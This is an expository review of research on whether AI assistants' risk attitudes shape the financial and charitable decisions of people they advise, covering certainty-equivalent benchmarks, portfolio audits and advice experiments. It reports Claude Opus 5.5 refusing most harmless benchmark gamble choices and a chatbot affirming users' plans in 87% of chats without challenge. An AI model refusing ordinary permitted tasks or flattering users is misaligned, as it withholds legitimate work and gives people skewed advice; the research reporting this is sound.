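# Do AI assistants' risk attitudes transfer to the decisions of the people they advise?

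## What it means for a risk attitude to pass from adviser to advised

Many people now consult AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini before making decisions about money, health and work. These assistants run on large language models (LLMs, or "models" for short). A model can lean towards caution or boldness when outcomes are uncertain, as a human adviser can. It is still unclear how much that leaning carries over to the decisions of the people it advises.

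Suppose two AI assistants are given the same facts about a client who is investing her savings for retirement in thirty years. One recommends putting 40% of the money in shares and the rest in bonds; the other recommends 70% in shares. Without advice, she would have chosen 55%. Her final choice may depend on which assistant she happens to use.

Models can recommend different levels of risk for the same client. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), an audit from Bond University in Australia, gave GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 the same 1,000 invented clients and had each model choose among portfolios with 30%, 60% or 90% in shares. All three agreed on 72.9% of the clients. Most of the disagreement came from Claude, which chose a riskier portfolio than GPT for 253 clients and a safer one for only three. Claude was not always the most likely to recommend the riskiest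 portfolio, however. For a 45-year-old man with moderate risk tolerance and thirty years to invest, the estimated chance of a recommendation to hold 90% in shares was 4% with GPT, 17% with Claude and 37% with Gemini. Chance variation explains little of these differences, because each model gave the same recommendation all five times for between 83% and 92% of clients.

King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) compares nine models with 190 professional advisers. After twenty years, £100,000 would have grown to an estimated £189,100 under the most cautious AI set-up and £230,700 under the average human recommendation, before fees.

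Two models can give different advice even if they have the same risk attitude, because they may expect different returns from shares or interpret the word "moderate" differently. To conclude that a risk attitude has passed from adviser to advised, researchers first need to measure it separately from everything else that affects the choice of portfolio.

### Risk attitude on a single gamble

Economists usually start from a much simpler choice, between a gamble and a sure payment. In one example, the gamble pays 20 tokens with 50% probability and otherwise nothing. Its expected value, or probability-weighted average payoff, is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 tokens. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, had models choose between this gamble and a sure payment, varied the payment from 5 to 15 tokens, and looked for the amount at which each model switched.

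That switching point is the certainty equivalent: the sure amount an agent finds exactly as good as the gamble. Subtract it from the expected value and the remainder is the risk premium, the average payoff the agent gives up in return for certainty. With made-up numbers for three agents:

| Agent | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium | Offered a sure 8 tokens | Offered a sure 12 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
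| Cautious (risk-averse) | 7 | 3 | takes the 8 | takes the 12 |
| Neutral | 10 | 0 | gambles | takes the 12 |
| Bold (risk-seeking) | 13 | −3 | gambles | gambles |

All three agents know the odds, but they differ in risk attitude, which is how readily an agent accepts uncertainty for a higher average payoff, given the same beliefs about the odds. The bold agent in the table accepts uncertainty even for a lower average payoff, as when it turns down a sure 12 for a gamble worth 10 on average. A premium of 3 tokens on one gamble can't be compared directly with a premium of 300 dollars on another, so Mikaelson and colleagues scale each premium by the spread of the payoffs before comparing across gambles.

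The table does not show whether someone prefers a small sure sum to a chance of a large one because she dislikes uncertainty or because she has little use for the larger sum. A client who needs exactly £30,000 for a house deposit next spring gains little from a chance at £60,000, so it would be odd to call her timid for refusing it. Economic models often combine the two reasons into one number. The distinction matters for advice because a good adviser should respond to the client's needs, whatever the adviser's own attitude to risk.

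### Attitude and belief

The phrase "given the same beliefs" matters in the definition because a change of belief can produce the same choice as a change of attitude. Suppose an adviser persuades the neutral agent that the gamble pays out only 35% of the time. The agent now values it at 0.35 × 20 = 7 tokens, the same value the cautious agent gives it at even odds. An observer who sees only the choices cannot tell whether the adviser changed the agent's beliefs or its risk attitude.

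A study can separate risk attitude from belief about the risk by asking for the belief directly. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 100 people tasks in drone navigation, emergency triage and investment. In each task, participants first reported how risky the situation looked and then chose an action. In triage, they rated how ill a patient seemed and then assigned a level of urgency. The researchers used many such pairs to fit a curve relating perceived risk to decisions, and they inferred the risk attitude from that curve. Two agents who judge a patient equally ill but assign different levels of urgency differ in attitude. If their ratings of the illness also differ, their beliefs may explain some or all of the difference in urgency.

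Advice can change the client's beliefs or her attitude to risk. The bolder of the two assistants might tell her that shares will return 7% a year, when she had expected 4%. Or it might leave her forecast alone and tell her that the expected return is worth the risk of a bad decade. Either could lead her to put more than 55% into shares.

An adviser's risk attitude can also affect a client's decision by changing her beliefs. A cautious model may emphasize past crashes when it explains its recommendation. The client then thinks a crash is more likely than she did before, and she buys fewer shares although her own risk attitude has not changed. A study that measured only her decision would detect the effect but misdescribe it as a change in her risk attitude.

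### Expression and pass-through

The path from the model to the decision has two stages, and each has its own measure. Expression is how far a model's own risk attitude shows in the advice it gives. Pass-through is the share of a difference between two pieces of advice that appears as a difference between the decisions of those who received them. Multiplied together they give the transfer:

transfer = expression × pass-through

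In the client example, if the two assistants held the same beliefs about returns but would put 25% and 85% in shares for themselves, their own choices would differ by 60 points. Their recommendations of 40% and 70% differ by 30 points, so expression would be 30/60 = 0.5. If clients like this one ended up with 49% in shares after the cautious advice and 61% after the bold advice, their decisions would differ by 12 points, and pass-through would be 12/30 = 0.4. Transfer would then be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, meaning that the gap between the clients' decisions is one-fifth of the gap between the assistants' own choices.

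*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates the content of AI advice from how strongly behaviour responds to it, and says the effect on households depends on both. Expression is narrower than content because it covers only the part of the advice that comes from the model's own attitude.

Because the two factors multiply, there is no transfer if either is zero. A model might take large risks in its own choices but recommend the standard portfolio for each client's age. Even a client who followed that advice exactly would not pick up the model's appetite for risk. There is also no transfer if the client ignores the advice, however strongly the model's risk attitude shapes it.

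*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment that shows pass-through without expression. Investors chose between two virtual funds that tracked the same index. Fees made one fund better whatever the market did, so risk attitudes had no bearing on the right choice, and a random draw determined which fund the chatbot promoted. Compared with no advice, promoting the better fund raised the share of investors choosing it by 23.6 percentage points, and promoting the worse fund lowered that share by 29.3 points. The opposite recommendations therefore left investors 52.9 points apart, a pass-through of roughly 0.5 if the recommendations are counted as 100 points apart. The chatbot had instructions to promote a fund, and ordinary advice may well move people less. Still, the experiment shows that AI advice can shift a financial decision a long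 way without carrying any attitude towards risk, so showing that advice influences decisions is not enough to show that risk attitudes transfer.

Expression is harder to identify, because advice also reflects the client. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, asked seven models to advise 800 real American households, varying only the household's stated willingness to take risks between two answers the same person had given two years apart. The recommended share of stocks moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, compared with 0.6 to 4.2 points when an identical prompt was repeated. A risky portfolio recommended to a risk-tolerant client may therefore reflect the client's attitude rather than the adviser's.

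A model's advice can depend on how a question is worded as well as on the facts it states. Choukhmane and colleagues found that their model recommended fewer shares in reply to prompts written by women, and they traced two-thirds of that gap to differences in what men and women wrote. A study that isolates expression therefore has to give different models the same facts about a client in the same words.

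A client's stated preferences can also keep a model's own risk attitude from affecting its advice. In another part of their audit, Bakshi and colleagues described 100 households whose stated willingness to take risk was 0 out of 10. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash both recommended no stocks for every household. If the two models' risk attitudes differ, no client in that group could have known it from the advice.

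Expression and pass-through vary from client to client, so multiplying their averages can give the wrong average transfer. Suppose half of all clients have no firm view. They leave the level of risk largely to the model (expression 0.8) and mostly follow its recommendation (pass-through 0.7). The other half state a clear preference and stick to it (expression 0.2, pass-through 0.1). Average expression is 0.5 and average pass-through is 0.4, which suggests a transfer of 0.2. The true average is (0.56 + 0.02)/2 = 0.29, and nearly all of it comes from the undecided clients. A study that measures expression on one set of clients and pass-through on another could underestimate the transfer and miss its concentration among undecided clients.

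### Three things "transfer" can mean

So far, transfer has meant that the client's decision depends on which assistant advises her, ending up at 49% with one and 61% with the other. This can happen without any change in her character. She may follow the advice because she thinks the assistant knows more than she does, or because she wants to be done with the matter.

A stronger claim is that her later choices, made without an assistant, also change. Suppose she and other clients value the 20-token gamble a month later. If those who had the bold assistant name a higher certainty equivalent than those who had the cautious one, their own attitudes have shifted. A gamble with stated odds tests this better than a second portfolio does, because a change in belief is less likely to be mistaken for a change in attitude. Psychologists have studied a similar effect between people, called risk contagion,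 in which a person's risk attitude shifts towards that of someone whose choices they have observed.

Transfer can also refer to a change in a whole population's average or spread. In the August version of *AI Financial Advice* (2026), the recommended share of equities averages about 65%. If savers' own choices were spread evenly from 20% to 80% in equities, and each saver moved 40% of the way towards 65%, the lowest share would rise to 38% and the highest would fall to 74%. The average would rise from 50% to 56%, and the range would shrink from 60 percentage points to 36. If everyone were instead advised to hold 50%, the range would shrink by the same amount but the average would not change.

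Individuals' risk-taking can change without changing the population average. If half of savers consult a cautious model and half a bold one, many portfolios may change while the average barely moves. The spread of risk-taking across people also deserves attention, since Sun and colleagues found a narrower range of risk attitudes among the models they tested than among the people.

### How many people ask

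Any effect on a population depends on how many people consult an assistant, and surveys give very different figures because they count different people. *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* (Kemp) reports a poll by Gallup and the financial firm Edward Jones, in which 18% of US adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools. The poll surveyed 5,075 adults aged 21 and over from 20 March to 6 April 2026, according to *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (Morga, 2026). The title of Morga's article overstates the result. Only about three-quarters of adults had sought any guidance, so the share of all adults who had used AI for it is nearer 13 or 14%. Use also falls steeply with age, from about a quarter of guidance-seekers among Gen Z and millennials to 7% among baby boomers.

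Figures for investors are much higher. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) cites recent surveys in which 54 to 70% of investors had used AI for investment information or to support a financial decision. The 54% figure comes from *AI and Investing*, a survey by Opinium with the Investment Association, the trade body for British fund managers. They surveyed 2,000 UK adults in June 2026, including 836 retail investors. While 54% of the investors had used AI for information about investing, only 11% had used it for ideas on what to buy and 12% to check their own decision. In the same survey, 43% of investors said they would use AI when choosing investments, compared with 28% of all adults.

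People consult chatbots about more than money. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that about four in ten use chatbots to search for information. A quarter or fewer use them for medical advice, and one in ten for emotional support.

Surveys provide less evidence about how much weight people give to the answers. In the Gallup poll, only 3% of US adults had a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise. Younger British investors seem more willing to act on AI's advice. *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports a survey that the UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), ran in July 2026 with 666 people aged 18 to 40 who held investments or were considering them. Of these, 38% thought it fine to make an investment decision based on AI output alone.

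## The risk attitudes models show in their own choices

An assistant can pass on a risk attitude only if it has one. Researchers mostly test whether it does with methods that economists developed for laboratory studies of people. They offer the model gambles or small hypothetical investments, with no client to consider, and record its choices.

### From a list of choices to a certainty equivalent

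The basic question in the benchmark by Mikaelson and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities offers a model either a sure 5 tokens or a gamble that pays 20 tokens or nothing at even odds. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a choice game and must pick one. The researchers ask the same question 50 times, because a model's answer can vary between runs, and then raise the sure amount one token at a time up to 15. In most of the experiments, each question arrives in a fresh conversation, so the model cannot see that it is part of a list, and the gamble comes before the sure amount half the time.

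This gives, for each sure amount x, the share of answers in which the model took the sure tokens. The researchers fit an S-shaped curve to those shares:

P(sure) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

The certainty equivalent is the amount at which the curve crosses 50%, or −a/b. With the made-up values a = −16 and b = 2, the certainty equivalent is 8 tokens, and the model takes a sure 7 tokens about 12% of the time and a sure 9 tokens about 88% of the time.

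OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scores 9.49, which Mikaelson and colleagues call perfect risk neutrality, although the gamble is worth 10 tokens on average. The gap most likely arises because the sure amounts change in whole-token steps. At a sure 10 tokens, the two options have the same expected value, so a risk-neutral agent may take either. If it takes the sure 10 but gambles when offered 9, the fitted curve crosses 50% near the midpoint, 9.5. GPT-5.6 behaves this way with dollar gambles too, switching to the gamble at the first sure amount below the expected value.

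A slightly risk-averse agent with a true certainty equivalent of 9.2 would give the same answers, so the test cannot distinguish strict risk neutrality from very mild risk aversion.

### The move towards neutrality

Mikaelson and colleagues gave this gamble to fifteen OpenAI models from five generations. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. GPT-4.1 gave up almost two and a half tokens of average payoff for certainty, while GPT-5.6 gave up about half a token. The smaller models moved toward risk neutrality less steadily, and some became more cautious between generations, but by GPT-5.6 every size was within about half a token of neutral.

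The researchers' explanation is that newer models work out the expected value and act on it. Older models came closer to risk neutrality when they wrote out their reasoning or saw all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier. But poor arithmetic does not explain the older models' caution. In a wider comparison of older and newer models from seven families, AI judges read the explanations behind 13,538 choices of the option with the lower expected value. Most of the older models had worked out the expected value, usually correctly, but then gave more weight to some detail of the scenario. Newer models do this less. Among choices that did follow expected value, the share of replies that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. This evidence is only suggestive because, as the researchers acknowledge, a model's explanation may not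 reveal what produced its choice.

The main panel has nine models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3-8B. For these models, the researchers varied whether the tokens at stake belonged to the model, a person or another AI. In a fourth version, the tokens belonged to a person and were worth 10 dollars each. Qwen3-8B is missing from the table below because it gave usable results in only six of the benchmark's 21 main settings.

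| Model | Certainty equivalent, own tokens | Certainty equivalent, a person's tokens | Change from own tokens to a person's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | −1.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | −0.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | −1.06 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | −0.53 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | −1.42 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | −1.12 |
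| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | −0.78 |

A score of 9.5 is risk-neutral, and most of these models score close to that when they play for themselves. All but GPT-5.6 become more cautious with a person's money. However, the prompt asked them to estimate what the person would prefer, so the extra caution may come from a belief that people dislike risk, which a model could hold while being neutral itself.

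Four models also became more risk-averse as the stakes rose. In a separate test, the researchers raised the gamble's expected value from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the expected value for a sure payment. That share rose from about 5% to about 15% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5, and from 10% to 24% for Sonnet 5. The largest gamble paid either $5 million or $15 million, and Sonnet 5 would have accepted roughly $7.6 million instead. GLM-5.2 looked risk-neutral in the token game, but it was even more risk-averse in a simple choice over dollars, where it would accept about $65 in place of an even chance of $400 or nothing.

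People also tend to become more cautious as stakes rise, and the models may have learned this from human examples. Because the models' caution changes with the stakes, a score on a 20-token gamble is a poor guide to how a model would handle someone's pension.

In one of the benchmark's scenarios, the model manages the retirement savings of public school teachers and must choose between a fund with a sure return and one that will return either 12% or 2% a year for a decade, at even odds. GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro treated nearly every other scenario as a bare gamble, but became cautious in this one. In one run GPT-5.6 chose a sure 5.5% a year. Over ten years that multiplies the money by 1.71, whereas the riskier fund multiplies it by 2.16 on average. The model's explanation was that a decade at 2% would threaten the teachers' retirement security.

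So models that are risk-neutral about tokens can be cautious about retirement savings, which are much closer to what people ask them about. But a pension manager has legal duties that a private saver lacks, so the same models might take more risk with a private saver's money.

### Claude Opus 5 and 5.5

Opus 5 departs from risk neutrality far more often than the other leading models. It was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen realistic scenarios, and the effects were largest when the scenario concerned the model's own standing. In one of these, Opus 5 chose rules that let an AI system make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review over rules that gave the system an even chance of making 80 or 10, an average of 45.

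It explained that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake and that human oversight catches errors it might miss. If that is right, this choice reveals little about its attitude to risk, because an agent that sees no benefit in 80 unreviewed decisions has no reason to gamble for them, even if it likes risk. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6, offered a sure 34 in the same scenario, calculated that the gamble averaged 45 and took it.

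Opus 5.5's risk attitude is harder to determine because it often refused to choose. It refused every time when the tokens were its own and 69% of the time when they belonged to a person, whereas Opus 5 had refused none of 17,750 requests. Mikaelson and colleagues describe the newer model as showing more extreme risk aversion, but leave it out of their main analysis. The exclusion is easier to defend than the description, because a refusal is neither the sure amount nor the gamble and so yields no certainty equivalent. The refusals also don't look like risk aversion. On the question about unreviewed decisions, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. The refusals came back with a code from a safety filter but no reason, so they may reflect how the filter reacts to certain wordings rather than how the model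 weighs a gamble.

### Whether the attitude carries across tasks

Real decisions rarely come with stated odds, so the method of Sun and colleagues is useful because it works from the risk each agent perceives. They ran GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek V3.2 through 100 trials each of every task. In the investment task, each model received the recent prices of three assets, rated the market's risk from 0 to 100 and divided its money among the assets.

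The researchers sorted the decisions in each task into five categories, from most cautious (1) to boldest (5). For each model, they fitted a curve giving the expected category at every level of perceived danger. The curve's average height is their measure of risk attitude, and its slope shows how strongly the model's choices respond to perceived danger. A model can therefore be bold on average and still become much more cautious as perceived danger rises.

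The triage and investment tasks separate belief from decision more cleanly than the drone navigation task does. In the drone task, participants rated the danger only after the flight, when they knew how it had gone. A pilot who took risks and crashed might rate the same course as more dangerous than one who took risks and got through.

Five of the six models ranked in the same order in all three tasks. From most cautious to boldest, they were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 Max and GPT-5.2. Grok 4 was the boldest of the six in the drone task and the most cautious in triage and investment. Excluding Grok 4, Sun and colleagues report a concordance coefficient of 1 (perfect agreement) between the tasks, with p = 0.017. With Grok 4 included, their published ranks give a coefficient of about 0.62 and, on the same test, a p of about 0.10.

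Grok 4 should arguably be treated separately because its decisions were erratic. When it perceived similar levels of danger in triage, it chose its most common level of urgency only 66% of the time, compared with 100% for Sonnet 4.5. But the evidence that it was erratic comes from the same data as the result that treating it separately would improve. A fair summary is that risk attitude carried over between quite different tasks for five models but not for Grok 4.

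A model that is more cautious than another in its own choices doesn't reliably give more cautious advice. Claude was more cautious than GPT here and in the token game, but in the Bond University audit a Claude model recommended riskier portfolios than a GPT model did.

Sun and colleagues suspect that the models span a narrower range of attitudes than people do because training on feedback from many people averages out individual differences. Part of the gap would appear anyway, since six draws from a population usually span less of it than a hundred do. People also had only fifteen minutes per task. If they completed fewer trials than the models, their scores would be noisier and therefore more spread out. A narrower range is plausible, but six models are too few to establish how narrow it is.

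### Where the attitudes may come from

A model could pick up a risk attitude from the human decisions described in its training text, or from the later training that turns it into a well-behaved assistant. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) tested the second possibility.

They began by measuring the risk attitudes of 50 models available in January 2025, using five methods. In one, the model had $10 and could bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the amount. Each dollar bet gains $0.155 on average (0.33 × 2.50 − 0.67 × 1.00), so a risk-neutral agent would bet all $10. Some models did, and others bet nothing. Models that a public leaderboard ranked as safer tended to be more cautious, but safety rank accounted for only about 9% of the variation in risk rank.

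The researchers then trained five models further on 178 questions from a standard set, each with a good and a bad answer, to make them more harmless, helpful and honest. The largest changes were in Mistral 7B, a small open model that had received little training of this kind:

| Task | Mistral 7B before | Mistral 7B after |
|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks, 0 to 10 | 6.28 | 4.05 |
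| Dollars bet out of 10 | 5.65 | 1.05 |
| Dollars bet out of 100 | 58.75 | 0 |
| Choice among six gambles, 1 (safest) to 6 | 4.05 | 2 |
| Investment in a share index fund, 0 to 10 | 5.84 | 3.49 |

GPT-4o had already given the preferred answer to more than 90% of the ethical questions, and its risk-taking barely changed. Across the five models, Ouyang and colleagues estimate that a 10% rise in the score on these questions lowers risk-taking by 2 to 8%. They calculated this from 500 answers per model, but repeated answers from one model are not evidence of how training affects another, so the estimate is effectively based on five cases. Of these, Mistral differs most from the other four.

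The experiment shows that such training can change a model's choices about money, even though few of the training questions had anything to do with risk. It is less clear whether the training gave the model a risk attitude. The original Mistral bet $8.16 out of $10 when told to be risk-loving and $1.78 when told to be risk-averse. The fully trained version bet nothing under either instruction. Ouyang and colleagues see this as a lasting aversion to risk, but a small model that gives the same answer whatever the instruction may have stopped responding to the question. The trained version's forecasts of companies' investment also collapsed, from an average of 0.124 to 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, and no longer predicted what the companies went on to do. The main comparison is between each trained model and its original, so it doesn't show whether further training on any small set of questions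 and answers would have had a similar effect.

All five models are now old. The first version of the study, *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (2024), covered 30 models and retrained only Mistral. The results are best read as evidence about a possible mechanism, that training for good behaviour makes models cautious, and the history of OpenAI's models since then does not fit it well. If such training always had this effect, GPT-5.6 should be more cautious than GPT-4.1, unless OpenAI did less of it or something else outweighed it, but GPT-5.6 is close to risk-neutral. Opus 5 did shift towards caution, as the mechanism would predict, but no one has shown that this kind of training is the reason. Mikaelson and colleagues leave open why the two models differ.

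Prompts can also change how much risk a model takes. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (Hartley, Hamill and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the models it tested were risk-neutral to begin with. The researchers then used prompts to alter the models' personalities along the five traits psychologists commonly use to describe people. Openness, roughly an appetite for new ideas and experiences, had the most influence on risk-taking, as it does in people. The more advanced models reproduced the human link between personality and risk, while the weaker ones did so inconsistently.

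*Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined how far models' risk aversion could be manipulated, including through gender and assigned roles. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite matched human behaviour in some respects but differed notably in others.

These effects matter for assistants because companies often write a character into the instructions that users never see. A model presented as an adventurous trading coach in one app could have a different risk attitude from the same model in its maker's own app, and testing the model without those instructions would not reveal the difference.

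### What can pass for an attitude

For the purposes of advice, a model's risk attitude should stay the same when the question is reworded and should help predict what the model will do in a new situation. A certainty equivalent from a single gamble does not guarantee either of these.

GPT-5.6's certainty equivalent hardly changed when Mikaelson and colleagues reworded the token game in 37 ways, including as legal prose and as a drill sergeant's orders, or when they added a sentence such as "It is a Tuesday" in 31 other versions. Using the model's score to predict its choices in other decisions is harder. Someone deciding whether to leave a steady job for a start-up can't give the model the payoffs and probabilities it needs to calculate an expected value. The model would have to estimate them or decide in some other way, and its neutral score gives little indication of how cautious it would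 then be. The benchmark also uses only even odds, while many of the decisions people bring to an assistant, such as whether to buy insurance or have a rare symptom checked, involve small chances of large losses.

Opus 5, by contrast, considers the circumstances of a choice, which a client might want from an adviser, but its answers also shift with details that should not matter. Its certainty equivalent differed by 1.46 tokens between seeing all the sure amounts together and seeing them one at a time, which is more than the 0.9 tokens it gave up for certainty when playing for itself. Its answers also varied more when it was given the same prompt repeatedly, with a spread of 0.31 tokens compared with less than 0.04 for GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Since a larger spread means less stable answers, Opus 5 is the least stable of the four, although Mikaelson and colleagues describe it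 as "substantially more stable" than the others.

Models' caution was also stable when a bad outcome triggered a stated consequence, as in some of the benchmark's scenarios, where a bridge would be closed or a bank seized. Models avoided these gambles however the researchers reworded the prompt. Where the bad outcome was just a lower number, such as less revenue or fewer trips, rewording shifted cautious choices much more easily. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively suggest that answers are stable when the scenario lets the model settle on one principle, such as maximising the average or never crossing a threshold. If so, a model could be risk-neutral in one conversation and very cautious in the next while applying each rule consistently, and its average score would not describe its behaviour in either.

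The evidence for a general attitude is therefore strongest where a model's position is consistent across different kinds of tasks, as it was for five of the six models that Sun and colleagues tested. Those models are at least a generation behind current ones. The Rethink Priorities benchmark is more recent, but it includes no GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4 model, and it produced no usable score for Opus 5.5.

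## From a model's own choices to the advice it gives

A client sees a model's advice rather than the gambles it would choose for itself, and that advice also depends on what she has told the model and how the conversation has gone. A recent experiment on charitable giving found a very large gap between a model's own choice and its advice.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without discussing it. After exclusions there were 572 participants, including the human advisers.

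The researchers also asked the model to make the decision itself. It gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 queries, whether the prompt cast it as the participant or as the adviser. In the live chats, it suggested an average of £36.7, close to the human advisers' £35.9.

These figures allow a rough estimate of expression. There are no figures for how much the human advisers would have given, but they came from the same pool as the people who decided without advice, who gave £30.4 on average. If the advisers would have given the same, the model's own choice was about £67 higher than theirs, while its suggestions were only 80p higher. Expression was therefore about 0.01, though given the spread of the suggestions, it could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.1. The estimate covers only the chats in which the adviser named an amount, which were 64% of those with the model and 33% of those with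 a person.

Maier and colleagues think the model came to resemble the human advisers by accommodating the user's point of view. The transcripts fit that explanation, since the model affirmed the user's plan in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged it. The adviser role alone can't explain the change, because the model still gave everything away when a single prompt put it in that role. But a chat differs from a single prompt in other ways too, such as letting the model talk about the charity and leave the amount to the user, which it did about a third of the time.

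The advice had no detectable effect on donations. People who talked to the model gave £25.8 on average (95% confidence interval £21.9 to £29.7), those who talked to a person gave £28.3 (£24.5 to £32.2), and those without advice gave £30.4 (£26.2 to £34.5). The evidence that the model had no effect is weak. Judging from these intervals, talking to it could have lowered donations by about £10 or raised them by about £1, and the data are only 2.4 times as likely under no effect as under the alternative the researchers specified. But a large push towards the model's own £97 is very unlikely. The similar results for human and AI advice are little evidence about pass-through, because both kinds of adviser suggested nearly the same amounts.

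All this concerns generosity, so it applies to risk only by analogy. How much to give and how much risk to take are both matters of preference, and a model can find reasons for almost any answer the user leans towards. But few people would take seriously a suggestion to give away an entire prize, so almost any real conversation would lower the £97 figure. Putting 40% or 70% of a portfolio in shares can both be reasonable advice for the same saver, so a conversation might narrow that difference less.

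### The risk in ordinary financial advice

*AI Financial Advice* examines what models recommend when people ask about money in their own words. In the March version, Choukhmane and colleagues had 1,000 US adults write messages to an AI adviser, describing their finances and asking how much to spend and how to invest. They then simulated 1,000 savers who start work at 22 with no money. Each year, a saver sends GPT-5.2 a message written by a real person of similar age, income and employment status, with the figures changed to match the saver's. A smaller model converts the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then draws that year's pay and market returns, and the process repeats each year up to age 89.

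Savers who followed GPT-5.2's advice held around 65% of their wealth in stocks on average, and this percentage declined after age 45. More than 99% of them invested in stocks. Among the real respondents, a third owned no stocks, and the rest held about 40% of their wealth in them. Most of these respondents would take more investment risk than they do now if they followed GPT-5.2's advice. Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results.

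Some of that risk may come from converting the advice into dollar amounts. In the researchers' worked example, a 22-year-old earning $29,480 a year asks for something "somewhat safe", with "preferably slow gain". GPT-5.2 recommends starting an emergency fund with $1,000, building it up to three to six months of essential spending, and investing in an index fund or a fund that adjusts with age. The smaller model turns this into $1,000 in bonds and $5,633 (85% of the year's savings) in shares. A cautious reader of the same reply might keep most of the money in a savings account, since an emergency fund covering three months' spending would take up much of it.

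Choukhmane and colleagues also estimated how risk-averse a saver would have to be for the advice to suit them best. They used a standard model in which the value of consuming an amount c in a year is

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for someone neutral towards risk and higher for someone more cautious. The advice from GPT-5.2 fits a γ of 5.2. Someone with that γ would give up about 2.5% of her total wealth to avoid a single gamble with an even chance of gaining or losing 10% of it.

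This need not conflict with the near-neutral choices that recent GPT models make in the token game. Someone with $50,000 and a γ of 5.2 would give up only about half a cent to get a sure $10 instead of an even chance of $20 or nothing. Such caution noticeably affects choices only when the stakes are large compared with a person's wealth. The same attitude to risk could therefore lead to near-neutral choices over 20 tokens and a mixed portfolio for retirement.

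It is doubtful, though, that the estimate of 5.2 measures GPT-5.2's own attitude to risk. The advice from Gemini 3 Flash fits almost the same value, 5.1, so both models may be repeating conventions they learned from similar financial writing. Different beliefs about returns seem to matter little, because the estimate for GPT-5.2 fell only to 4.7 when a more formal prompt stated the expected returns. The advice also doesn't rebalance as a stable attitude would require. In the standard model, a saver with a constant γ sells some stocks after prices rise, to return to her preferred level of risk. GPT-5.2's recommendations instead let the proportion held in stocks drift almost one-for-one with the market, probably because its replies mostly dealt with new savings and left existing investments alone.

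The gender gap in the advice shows how much the advice depends on the question. Choukhmane and colleagues randomly added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the 83% of messages that did not mention the writer's gender. Messages written by women led to equity shares 0.92 percentage points lower than messages written by men, regardless of the label. The female label lowered the share by another 0.54 points, regardless of who wrote the message, for a combined gap of 1.46 points. When the simulation used all the messages, including those that stated a gender, the gap was 3.48 points and women ended up with about 4% less wealth at 60.

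Both parts of the gap could have causes other than the model's own attitude to risk. The women's messages may have expressed different wishes, and the model may have responded to the label by guessing what women want or by repeating a stereotype from its training data.

### Safer than a professional, riskier than an index fund

The findings of two other studies seem to conflict on whether AI advice is cautious. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, gave the same ten fictional clients to 190 professional advisers from private banks in Western Europe, a group of students, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash-Lite. For each client, the adviser, student or model chose one of seven ready-made portfolios, which held between 19% and 86% in shares. The models did the task with only the client's details, and again with a profile of one of the human advisers added, including that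 adviser's own investments.

| Adviser | Average portfolio, 1 (safest) to 7 | Approximate share in equities |
|---|---|---|
| Professional advisers | 3.68 | 49% |
| Students | 3.42 | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 3.50 | 47% |
| GPT-4o with an adviser's profile | 2.81 | 39% |
| Gemini 2 Flash-Lite | 2.53 | 36% |
| Gemini 2 Flash-Lite with an adviser's profile | 3.02 | 41% |

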